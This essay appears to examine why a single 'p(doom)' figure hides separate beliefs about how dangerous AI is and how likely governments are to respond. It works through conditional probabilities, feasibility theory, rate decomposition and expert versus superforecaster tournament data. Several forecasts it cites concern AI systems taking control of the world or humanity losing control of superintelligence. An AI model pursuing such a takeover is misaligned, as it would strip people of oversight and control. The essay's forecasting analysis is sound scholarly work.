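# Separating beliefs about catastrophe from beliefs about political feasibility in AI risk forecasts

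## What a single probability of AI catastrophe leaves out

Researchers, company executives and professional forecasters often express their worry about advanced artificial intelligence as one number, the probability that it ends in catastrophe for humanity. Suppose two people both say 20%. The first thinks AI is extremely dangerous and nearly sure to end badly if companies keep building it, but she expects governments to become alarmed in time and take drastic action. The second thinks it is moderately dangerous and expects almost nobody to do anything about it. Someone who heard only their numbers would conclude that they agree.

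The two forecasters agree on little. If the first learned that every government had given up on AI safety, her probability of catastrophe would rise sharply towards certainty. The second forecaster's would stay the same, because he had already assumed this. They would probably also disagree about what to do next, since she thinks nearly all of humanity's safety depends on the political response, while he thinks most of it comes from the technology not being very dangerous.

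### A number for a belief

Some probabilities come from counting. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check his figure. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no cases to count, and a probability of AI catastrophe is therefore subjective. It measures how strongly a particular person believes a catastrophe will happen, given what that person knows. One person's probabilities must still be consistent with each other, so someone who gives 20% to extinction by 2050 can't give 10% to extinction by 2100. But two people can each be consistent and still give very different probabilities.

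The Cosmos Institute takes this as grounds for rejecting the number. It argues that no outcome could show a 30% forecast to be wrong, since 30% allows for both catastrophe and its absence. The institute also objects that researchers have no model for deriving a probability of extinction from laboratory findings, such as a known flaw in a safety technique, partly because the steps in between include the behaviour of rival governments. The second objection seems right, and it is a good reason to break the number into separate questions, some of them about far more ordinary events. For example, whether a given country passes a licensing law for AI developers by 2028 will be known by a set date, and forecasting tournaments often score people on questions like it.

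### What people mean by "p(doom)"

The probability of AI catastrophe is usually called "p(doom)". The term began in the late 2000s as a joke among rationalists, an internet community that likes to put probabilities on things, and spread widely in 2023, when AI researchers signed public warnings about the technology. When used more carefully, it means the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites estimates as far apart as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist.

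People use the phrase much more loosely in conversation. King (2024) complained in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that it can refer to the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, among other things. People who don't say which they mean will talk past each other.

In *My views on "doom"*, Christiano (2023), a researcher in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), separated dying from having a bad future, because AI systems could end up governing the world without killing everyone. He also separated dying now from dying later, because AI might speed up technological change so much that people survive the AI itself but something else kills them shortly afterwards. He put 22% on an AI takeover, 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed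 up its future within the same ten years. His p(doom) is therefore 20% or 46%, depending on what the questioner means by doom. He asked readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day and 33% the next.

This looseness reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted three researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Samuel Marks spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and gave no number. A second article, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), put Hubinger's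 figure next to Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is the highest of the three, but it doesn't show that he is the most worried, because his category is broader than extinction and some of his 25% may well consist of futures in which most people are still alive.

Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has also given two probabilities of AI catastrophe. In 2024 he said his independent impression was above 50%, but he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to account for the opinions of people who disagree with him. Two people forecasting the same event by the same date may therefore be reporting different things, one an independent impression and the other an estimate adjusted for disagreement.

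Formal surveys ask a more precise question but still leave some ambiguity. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question combined two outcomes and set no date. A version limited to the next hundred years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%, so the missing date seems to have made little difference.

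A smaller change of wording bears more directly on politics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses when they adapted the undated question for their audience. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. Most of the difference from Grace's result probably has nothing to do with the added word, since the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had advanced a great deal in the more than two years between the surveys. But the organisers list the word among the possible causes, and they are right to. On a natural reading, someone who answers about unimpeded AI leaves out whatever governments and companies might do to impede it, which makes the question different from Grace's.

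### Experts and superforecasters

Most studies of these probabilities draw on two kinds of forecaster. Organisers choose domain experts, such as AI or biosecurity researchers, for their knowledge of the risk in question. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought the two groups together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes 170 participants, half superforecasters and half experts from university departments, research laboratories and think tanks, who debated 59 questions about long-run risks.

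Most superforecasters earned the title in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments of the 2010s. Others did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and its operator then added them to its pool, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The report also cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Though superforecasters are generalists, they do not necessarily expect slow progress in AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

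Neither group's record carries over neatly to the question of catastrophe. Superforecasters built theirs on questions with short horizons, plenty of similar past events and a chance to correct course. As the Cosmos Institute argues, being right about elections is weak evidence that someone will be right about an event without precedent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, were unfamiliar with the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least worried.

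Estimating a single probability of catastrophe also requires knowledge of both AI and politics. A machine-learning researcher has no special training in predicting what legislatures will do. A superforecaster who has spent years on geopolitical questions may well be better at that, but worse at judging whether an AI system will stay under control.

### How hard the problem is, and how well people will handle it

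An unconditional probability of catastrophe, written P(catastrophe), covers every way things might go. A conditional probability covers only the futures in which some condition holds. For example, P(catastrophe | no treaty) is the probability of catastrophe given no treaty, with the bar read as "given".

Here, the headline probability is the forecaster's unconditional probability of catastrophe, which already accounts for everything they expect society to do. The response is what governments, companies and the public do to reduce the danger, including regulation, a treaty, a pause, safety research and safeguards. A conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that a specified response is, or is not, in place.

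People easily confuse conditional forecasts with headline probabilities. Axios quoted Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, as expecting humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if companies build it without more robust alignment. This forecast is conditional, so although it sounds like a very high p(doom), it would be consistent with a low headline probability if he also expected the better alignment work to come first.

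Raymond Arnold's post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, makes the separation explicit. It reprints a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic and best-known writers on AI risk, that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of the world. Yudkowsky wanted people to give probabilities conditional on action or, better still, to name the policy they think would prevent extinction. Arnold found the policy question harder to answer and suggested that people at least separate the probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, from the probability of doom all things considered. He saw these numbers as reflecting two questions, how hard it is to navigate superintelligence and how competently humanity will navigate it. He thought that without some such separation,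 p(doom) tends to reflect people's mood.

One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number could drastically overstate the danger. People would then quote it as a forecast, and the proposal might cause the confusion it was meant to fix. Judging by the wording of Arnold's proposal, I think the objection applies more to his numbers than to his questions.

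Assuming "present techniques" rules out technical progress as well as political change, though engineers may well improve their methods without political pressure. The difficulty of the problem is still a separate question from how well people will handle it.

In an earlier comment on the same forum, posted under Christiano's *My views on "doom"*, the commenter made almost the same distinction, separating disagreements about intelligence and alignment as technical problems from disagreements about geopolitics and the behaviour of powerful people and organisations. The commenter put the probability of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95% or more if AI governance is non-existent or mostly ineffective, because building such an AI seemed easier than aligning it. The commenter declined to give a firm number for the probability that governments and the rest of society react correctly,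 but had lowered it because of the world's handling of COVID and the race between AI companies, and raised it slightly because of the reaction to a recent open letter on AI.

The 95% needs careful handling. Christiano replied that "no intervention" is hard to define, and the commenter then explained that the condition was something else: whatever measures people try turn out to be insufficient, given how large the danger really is. On that reading the figure is high almost by definition. If the measures fall short of what the danger requires, only luck is left, and even someone who thinks AI fairly safe could accept the 95%, since on that view the measures required are slight and people will almost certainly manage them. To learn how dangerous the commenter thinks the technology is, one has to ask how drastic a sufficient response would be. (The answer was "massive and draconian".)

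The commenter also noted that, because the first quantity was so close to 1, every shift in the overall probability came from the second. Someone with these beliefs could therefore halve their p(doom) without changing their opinion of the technology.

In the spring of 2023, a reader asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI scenarios, why his probability of AI catastrophe had dropped from about 85% to 70%. He mentioned some progress in alignment and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, but most of his reasons were political: eminent researchers had voiced their fears in public, the warnings had been received better than he expected, and the big laboratories were saying that the technology needed regulation. Another participant, looking back over the same events, had become more pessimistic, partly because they had lost hope that humanity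 would handle the risk especially competently.

Kokotajlo's estimate fell from 85% to 70% largely because he expected governments to do more. A government that saw only the drop might conclude that AI was turning out safer than people had feared, and ease off. That could be reasonable if better alignment methods had lowered the estimate.

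## The arithmetic of splitting a forecast

Probability theory has a short formula for taking a headline probability apart. Let U stand for the catastrophe and R for some response, such as a licensing law for AI developers. Every possible future either contains the response or lacks it. The forecaster can therefore estimate the risk in each kind of future, weight it by how likely that kind is, and add the results:

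P(U) = P(R) × P(U | R) + P(not R) × P(U | not R)

This is the law of total probability. P(R) is the adoption probability, and the two terms with a vertical bar are the conditional risks with and without the response. Since P(not R) is 1 − P(R), a forecaster chooses three numbers, and many combinations of them give the same headline forecast.

Forecasters A and B both said 20%. Forecaster A, who fears the technology but trusts governments to act, gives the response an 80% chance of adoption. She puts the risk at 5% if it is adopted and 80% if it isn't. Forecaster B, who expects little from governments, gives the response a 20% chance of adoption and puts the risk at 4% with it and 24% without it.

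A: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

B: 0.20 × 0.04 + 0.80 × 0.24 = 0.008 + 0.192 = 0.20

A and B almost agree about how safe the world would be with the response in place, but they disagree about what would happen without it and how likely it is to arrive. Sixteen of the twenty percentage points in A's forecast come from the one-in-five chance that the response never arrives.

This example assumes that the difference between the two conditional risks is the effect of the response, though in real forecasts adoption can also be evidence about existing conditions. The effect is then 75 points for A and 20 for B. If the probability of adoption rises by ten points, A's headline forecast falls by 7.5 points and B's by 2. If the response becomes impossible, A's rises to 80% and B's to only 24%.

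### More than one level of response

Governments can do a little or a lot, so the forecaster can use the formula with any number of levels of action, provided that the levels cover every possibility and don't overlap. The headline forecast is still the sum, over all levels, of each level's probability times the risk at that level.

Suppose A's "response" covers two levels, a national licensing law (40% likely, with a risk of 8%) and an international treaty (40% likely, with a risk of 2%). The remaining 20% is the chance of no response, with a risk of 80%. Her headline forecast is still 3.2 + 0.8 + 16 = 20%, and her 5% risk "with the response" is the average of 8% and 2%.

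Now she hears that treaty talks have stalled, and she moves 20 points of probability from the treaty to the licensing law. Her risk "with the response" rises to 6.5% and her headline figure to 21.2%, though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous AI is under a law or under a treaty. Because she defined the response too loosely, purely political news changed a number that looks like a technical judgement. The same can happen to the risk "without the response". B's 24% without a treaty might be based on companies continuing to test their models voluntarily, or on their stopping, and a reader can't tell which unless B says so.

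### Trying and succeeding

A large response such as a treaty rarely comes about unless somebody works for it. If T means that the relevant actors seriously try, and if the response never arrives without an attempt, the adoption probability splits in two:

P(R) = P(T) × P(R | T)

B's 20% could be a 25% chance that governments try multiplied by an 80% chance that they succeed if they do, or an 80% chance that they try multiplied by a 25% chance that they succeed. In the first case he thinks governments could succeed but probably won't try, and in the second he expects them to try and fail.

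The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. If governments probably won't try, raising the chance that they try by ten points adds eight points to the chance of adoption and lowers B's headline forecast by 1.6 points. If they will probably try and fail, the same ten points add only 2.5 points to the chance of adoption and lower the forecast by half a point. It would then be better to work on the chance of success, for example by developing ways for inspectors to check that companies comply.

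This short version assumes that a failed attempt leaves the world as it was. But failed negotiations might get the parties into a useful habit of talking, or create enough mistrust to speed up a race. To account for these effects, a forecaster needs a separate branch for failed attempts, with its own conditional risk.

### What "feasible" means

Philosophers made much the same split when asking what politics can reasonably demand of people. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012) start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could bring it about. They treat feasibility as a relation between particular agents, the actions and outcomes those agents pursue, and the historical circumstances. They also distinguish a categorical test, which sorts proposals into feasible and infeasible, from a comparative test, which ranks them by how feasible they are.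 The comparative test suits forecasting better because probabilities come in degrees.

An earlier paper, *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007), defines an action as feasible if it has a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". It rejects two simpler definitions, that feasible means possible and that it means likely. Neither logic nor the laws of nature prevent a person with no medical training from successfully performing a delicate brain operation, but it isn't feasible because they would have no reasonable chance of success if they tried. Conversely, a father may be so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible because he could easily get there if he tried.

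Their definition is P(R | T) with a threshold added. Here, too, political feasibility means how likely a response is to be achieved if the relevant actors seriously try. The probability that they try, P(T), is separate. A politician who calls a law infeasible because her colleagues have no interest in it is estimating P(T).

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, explains why the distinction matters morally. On his definition, people are able to do something if they would generally succeed when they tried and kept at it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, but he holds that people aren't excused from doing something just because they won't do it. In his example, Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he will never try to help her. Joe would tend to succeed if he tried, so he can help her and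 may well be obliged to. Luck doesn't count as ability on this test, so nobody is able to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, even though someone might happen to do it.

A person who cannot bring himself to act falls somewhere between "won't" and "can't". Estlund argues that he may still be able to act, and that failing to summon the will doesn't release him from the duty. The philosopher David Wiens disputed this, and Estlund (2015) defended it in *Reply to Wiens*. A forecaster can leave the dispute open, because the probability of adoption is low whether a government that cannot bring itself to regulate is called unable or unwilling. The dispute matters more to anyone trying to change that government's mind because, as Estlund also points out, what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives around them.

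None of this makes an unpopular policy a good plan. Estlund's *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) defends very demanding standards only for principles of justice, not for practical proposals. In his earlier paper, he says more bluntly that an institutional proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will tend to behave.

### A treaty that nobody attempts

Suppose the United States and China would have a 70% chance of agreeing on an enforceable limit to AI development if both negotiated seriously, but there is only a 5% chance that both will. The probability of adoption is then 3.5%. On the definition above, such a treaty is feasible, as in the hockey example, though many people would say it isn't. No such treaty exists, but when nobody has tried to negotiate one, its absence is evidence about how willing governments are to try, and only very weak evidence about whether they would succeed.

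Whether the treaty is feasible, though, depends on who is trying to get it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the United States negotiates seriously and a 20% chance that China joins in if it does, which gives the 5% chance that both try. An American president who makes a serious effort then has a 20% × 70% = 14% chance of getting the treaty. The treaty is quite feasible for the two governments together but a long shot for either one alone. Brennan and Southwood warn in a footnote that the agent who ought to act must be the same agent for whom the action is feasible, and that the word "we" makes it easy to slide from one group to another. "We could stop this if we wanted to" may be true of humanity even if it is false of each person who says it. The article *Feasibility*, on individual and collective action, argues that some demands on groups seem feasible but are not, and proposes revising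 the conditional definition for that reason.

An estimate of political feasibility also depends on what counts as trying. Estlund's test includes the words "and not give up", and governments often do give up. One forecaster might say that both governments have a 50% chance of opening talks and a 7% chance of concluding a treaty if they do. Another might count only governments that persist when the talks become difficult, and give a 5% chance that both persist and a 70% chance of a treaty if they do. Both forecasters put the overall chance of a treaty at 3.5%. They could hold identical views about everything the two governments will do and still report feasibilities of 7% and 70%, so forecasters need to state who is trying and how hard.

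### Which part a decision needs

A legislator deciding how to vote on an AI law most needs to know the difference between the conditional risks. If A is right, the law removes 75 points of risk and is worth almost any sacrifice. If B is right, it removes 20 points, which is still a great deal, but she would have more reason to look for a less burdensome law that does nearly as well. The headline forecast doesn't help her because it is 20% in both cases. She also shouldn't vote against a law she thinks is good because it probably won't pass, since her own vote helps decide whether it does.

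She does have to predict what other people will do afterwards. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, a character from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who is asked to review a book but would never write the review if he accepted. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept. Both can be true because accepting is good only if he also writes the review. Similarly, a licensing law might rely on future governments to pay for inspectors. If they won't pay, the relevant conditional risk is the risk with an unenforced law, and a weaker law that needs no inspectors might be the better choice.

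A campaigner choosing between causes can estimate the value of a campaign by multiplying the effect of the response by how far the campaign could raise its probability of adoption. Certain adoption would lower A's headline forecast from 20% to 5% and B's from 20% to 4%, which are similar reductions. But A's 15-point reduction would take only a 20-point rise in the probability of adoption, while B's 16-point reduction would take an 80-point rise. If a year of campaigning raised that probability by five points, it would reduce risk by 3.75 points on A's view and 1 point on B's, assuming that the last points are no harder to gain than the others, though they may well be. If the response fell through, A's forecast would rise by 60 points and B's by 4, so a campaigner who shares A's beliefs has good reason to spend money defending a law that everyone already expects to pass.

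Someone who has to plan for whatever happens, such as an official deciding how much to put into emergency reserves, needs the headline probability. She can't influence the politics, and it makes no difference to her budget whether governments are unable to act or merely unwilling. Estlund allows for this. He gives the example of men who cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. In some practical contexts one has to treat that fact as a constraint, but the requirement not to discriminate still holds.

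The planner still benefits from knowing the parts, because she can use them to decide how to react to news. If the response fails for good, she should move to 80% if she shares A's beliefs and to 24% if she shares B's. She can also use the parts to decide what sort of catastrophe to prepare for. Futures without the response account for 80% of A's probability of catastrophe and 96% of B's, so an emergency plan that depends on a competent AI regulator would lack that regulator in most catastrophes.

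### Dividing up a disagreement

The formula can also show how much of a disagreement between two forecasters is political. The method is to start with one forecaster's numbers, replace them with the other's one component at a time, and watch the headline move. With two components, the adoption probability and the pair of conditional risks, there are four combinations:

| | A's risks (5% with, 80% without) | B's risks (4% with, 24% without) |
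|---|---|---|
| A's adoption probability (80%) | 20% | 8% |
| B's adoption probability (20%) | 65% | 20% |

A's headline forecast is 20%. If she adopted B's view of politics, it would rise by 45 points to 65%. If she then adopted B's view of the danger as well, it would fall by 45 points to 20%, which is B's forecast. By this calculation, politics and danger each account for 45 points of disagreement, and the two cancel out.

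Swapping in the other order gives a different answer. Replacing A's view of the danger with B's less frightening one lowers her headline by 12 points, to 8%. Replacing her view of politics with B's then raises it by 12 points, back to 20%. The political disagreement now accounts for 12 points instead of 45, although neither forecaster has changed an opinion. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, losing the response raises the forecast much more for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous without it. The size of the political difference therefore depends on whose view of the danger is used.

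Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often, and usually both are true to some extent. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference into the parts due to each cause. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula. To measure the effect of age, it multiplies the difference in each age group's share of the population by the average of the two countries' death rates for that group, and to measure the effect of the death rates, it multiplies the difference in each group's death rate by the average of the two shares.

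Her method applies exactly to forecasts if futures with and without the response replace the age groups, adoption probabilities replace the population shares, and conditional risks replace the death rates. Going from A to B, the share of futures with the response falls by 60 points, and the average risk in those futures is 4.5%, which gives −2.7 points. The share without it rises by 60 points, and the average risk there is 52%, which gives +31.2. Politics therefore contributes +28.5 points and danger −28.5. Each figure is the average of the results from the two orders.

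Kitagawa also had a version that reports the interaction separately. Measured from A's starting point, politics alone contributes +45 points, danger alone −12, and the interaction between them −33. The simple averages split the interaction equally between politics and danger. The Census Bureau's 1993 manual, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, prefers to have no interaction term because the results are easier to interpret. That is a fair reason, but a reader who sees only 28.5 for politics won't know that the figure could have been 12 or 45, so it seems better to report the range as well.

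Three components have six possible orders, and four have 24. The general solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint gain among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use it with inputs in place of players. The Shapley value is the only method with four properties: the contributions add up to the total, the order of the inputs makes no difference, an input that never affects the outcome gets zero, and scaling or adding outcomes scales or adds the contributions in the same way. *The groupwise decomposition* (Paglino, 2026) proves for a closely related demographic problem that such averages add up exactly even when the quantity is not a simple sum of its parts.

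For three components, a swap made first or last gets a weight of one third, and each of the two possible swaps in the middle gets one sixth. Treating A's and B's two conditional risks as separate components gives +28.5 points for adoption, −28 for the risk without the response and −0.5 for the risk with it, so nearly all of their technical disagreement is about the risk without the response.

Dividing the components more finely can change the result. Suppose A is certain that governments will try and gives them an 80% chance of success, while B gives an 80% chance of trying and a 25% chance of success. Counting trying and succeeding as two components instead of one is enough to raise the total for politics from 28.5 to 29.5 points. An extension by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which Audoly and colleagues also describe, prevents this by letting related inputs move as a group.

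The averages are a convention for dividing up an overlap, and they don't show what A would think if she lost confidence in governments. They also assume that one belief can change while the other stays fixed, which may be unrealistic if people who think AI is very dangerous expect governments to notice the danger. Calculating them requires each forecaster's adoption probability and conditional risks, so two headline forecasts of 20% are not enough.

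## The lasting gap between AI experts and generalist forecasters

The best-known comparison of AI experts with superforecasters is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked participants for their overall probabilities of various disasters and for their reasoning, but not for the probability that governments would adopt a response or for the risk if they did. Participants' expectations of governments therefore appear only in their written reasoning.

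The tournament ran from June to October. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results, also produced with the institute, reverses these figures, but this must be a slip, since its table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological risks, the climate or long-run risks in general. The organisers approached universities, company laboratories and organisations concerned with existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and chose from hundreds of volunteers.

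### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

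The organisers paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030. This wouldn't work for a question about 2100, so they also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded the closest guesses, a method called reciprocal scoring. The probabilities usually quoted from the tournament are the participants' own beliefs, which Karger says carried no such reward.

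The AI questions had precise definitions. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. If AI systems took control of the world for good but killed hardly anyone, that would count as neither, so both outcomes are narrower than existential catastrophe. Hadshar gives these final medians:

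| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for AI-caused catastrophe is nearly six times theirs. Experts don't simply worry more about everything, since both groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks.

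The debate slightly narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction by 2100. Before it, the AI experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio between the medians fell from twelve to eight. Karger warned against reading much into even this change, since the experts might have been reacting to the news at the time. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other.

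"Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk" suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they were unlikely to be embarrassed by feedback on forecasts about the distant future. As evidence, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

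Some participants had simpler explanations for why the gap persisted. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one doubted that slow written threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls instead. Another recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning and had to rely on their notes. Such conditions make it hard to change anyone's mind, so the failure to converge is only weak evidence that the disagreement can't be resolved.

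### Regulation in the written reasons

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar collected the main ones. People with low forecasts thought that governments would regulate AI successfully, that nobody would give AI control of critical systems, since the danger would be obvious, and that humans would defend themselves in a conflict with AI. They also expected the field of AI safety to keep growing. People with high forecasts thought that regulation would fail and that people would hand over control for the large gains in efficiency. Some added that society would invest too little in safety, partly because the danger sounds strange.

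One team reported that its optimists expected regulation and control to develop if and when AI became a risk. These optimists had therefore already lowered their headline risk estimates to account for that response.

Many of the other reasons for low forecasts had nothing to do with politics. Some participants doubted that existing methods would ever produce very advanced AI. Others pointed out how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, and how little an AI would gain by it. Several stressed human ingenuity and people's ability to adapt to enormous changes. Adaptation depends partly on policy, such as government food stockpiles, but people also survive disasters without government help.

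Karger thought the two groups disagreed less about how capable AI would become than about whether regulation, or harm, would follow. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, which he considered fairly close. They differed much more on whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. AI experts gave this a 25% chance and superforecasters 2–3%. He thought someone might expect very capable AI but slow growth, because society would adopt the technology gradually and under regulation.

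According to Karger, the less worried participants thought regulation might both stop people from using dangerous systems and slow AI progress itself. If so, different expectations about regulation could explain some of the 14-year difference in dates for advanced AI, even though such a date looks like a purely technical forecast. But Karger cautioned that his staff had condensed an enormous amount of text into a few themes. The summaries show which arguments people made, but not how much each one affected their forecasts.

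We also can't tell from the medians how much of the gap comes from beliefs about political feasibility. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster agree that the risk of extinction is 5% without an adequate response and zero with one. If the expert thinks that response has a 40% chance of happening and the superforecaster thinks it has a 92.4% chance, their headline forecasts are 3% and 0.38%, as in the tournament, and the whole gap comes from their beliefs about political feasibility. But they would make the same headline forecasts if both gave the response a 50% chance and the expert put the risk without it at 6% and the superforecaster at 0.76%. The gap would then come entirely from their beliefs about the risk without a response.

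A survey after the tournament included questions that asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070, but the questions didn't specify any response to it. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, and the AI experts' was 6%. Without the assumption, the same participants had given medians of 0.225% and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' estimate. However, the later question, as she quotes it, asked about human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts as a whole had also given medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause. The comparison may therefore be a very poor measure of how much the arrival of such systems would add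 to the risk.

Even so, a sixfold difference remained when everyone assumed the same technology, so doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive can't explain all of the gap.

### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Experts also dropped out far more often (51% against 19%, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement). The commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon die out.

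Selection may also have made the gap look smaller. Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than average.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that researchers who know little about AI safety tend to worry less. If that is right, the choice of experts matters. But the far larger 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues produced a median of 5% for a somewhat broader outcome, so the tournament's 3% doesn't look inflated. Karger made a similar point about earlier expert surveys. This is only partly reassuring, because worried researchers may also be more likely to answer a survey.

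Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers, gives the sceptics some support. The best scorers tended to give lower risks themselves. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the superforecasters' median. But that top fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting what will happen by 2100. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which may be because many of them know each other.

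### Two per cent or one in thirty million

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

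It's hard to say which answer to believe. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, with no particular figure in mind. If experts and superforecasters answer similarly, the tournament's percentages could be far too high. An employee of the institute replied that the wording should affect these groups less, because experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That sounds right, but the institute hadn't tested it on either group. Another commenter observed that even a much smaller effect could change the estimates.

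The question's wording is a better objection to the level of the forecasts than to the gap between experts and superforecasters. Both groups answered the same question, and both gave tiny probabilities for asteroids. The wording could explain the gap only if it raised experts' forecasts more than superforecasters' on AI in particular.

Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They might believe that institutions cope badly with danger, in which case part of the gap on AI would come from a general view of politics. But the same pattern would appear if some people choose larger numbers than others for any unlikely event.

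### What the accuracy follow-up tested

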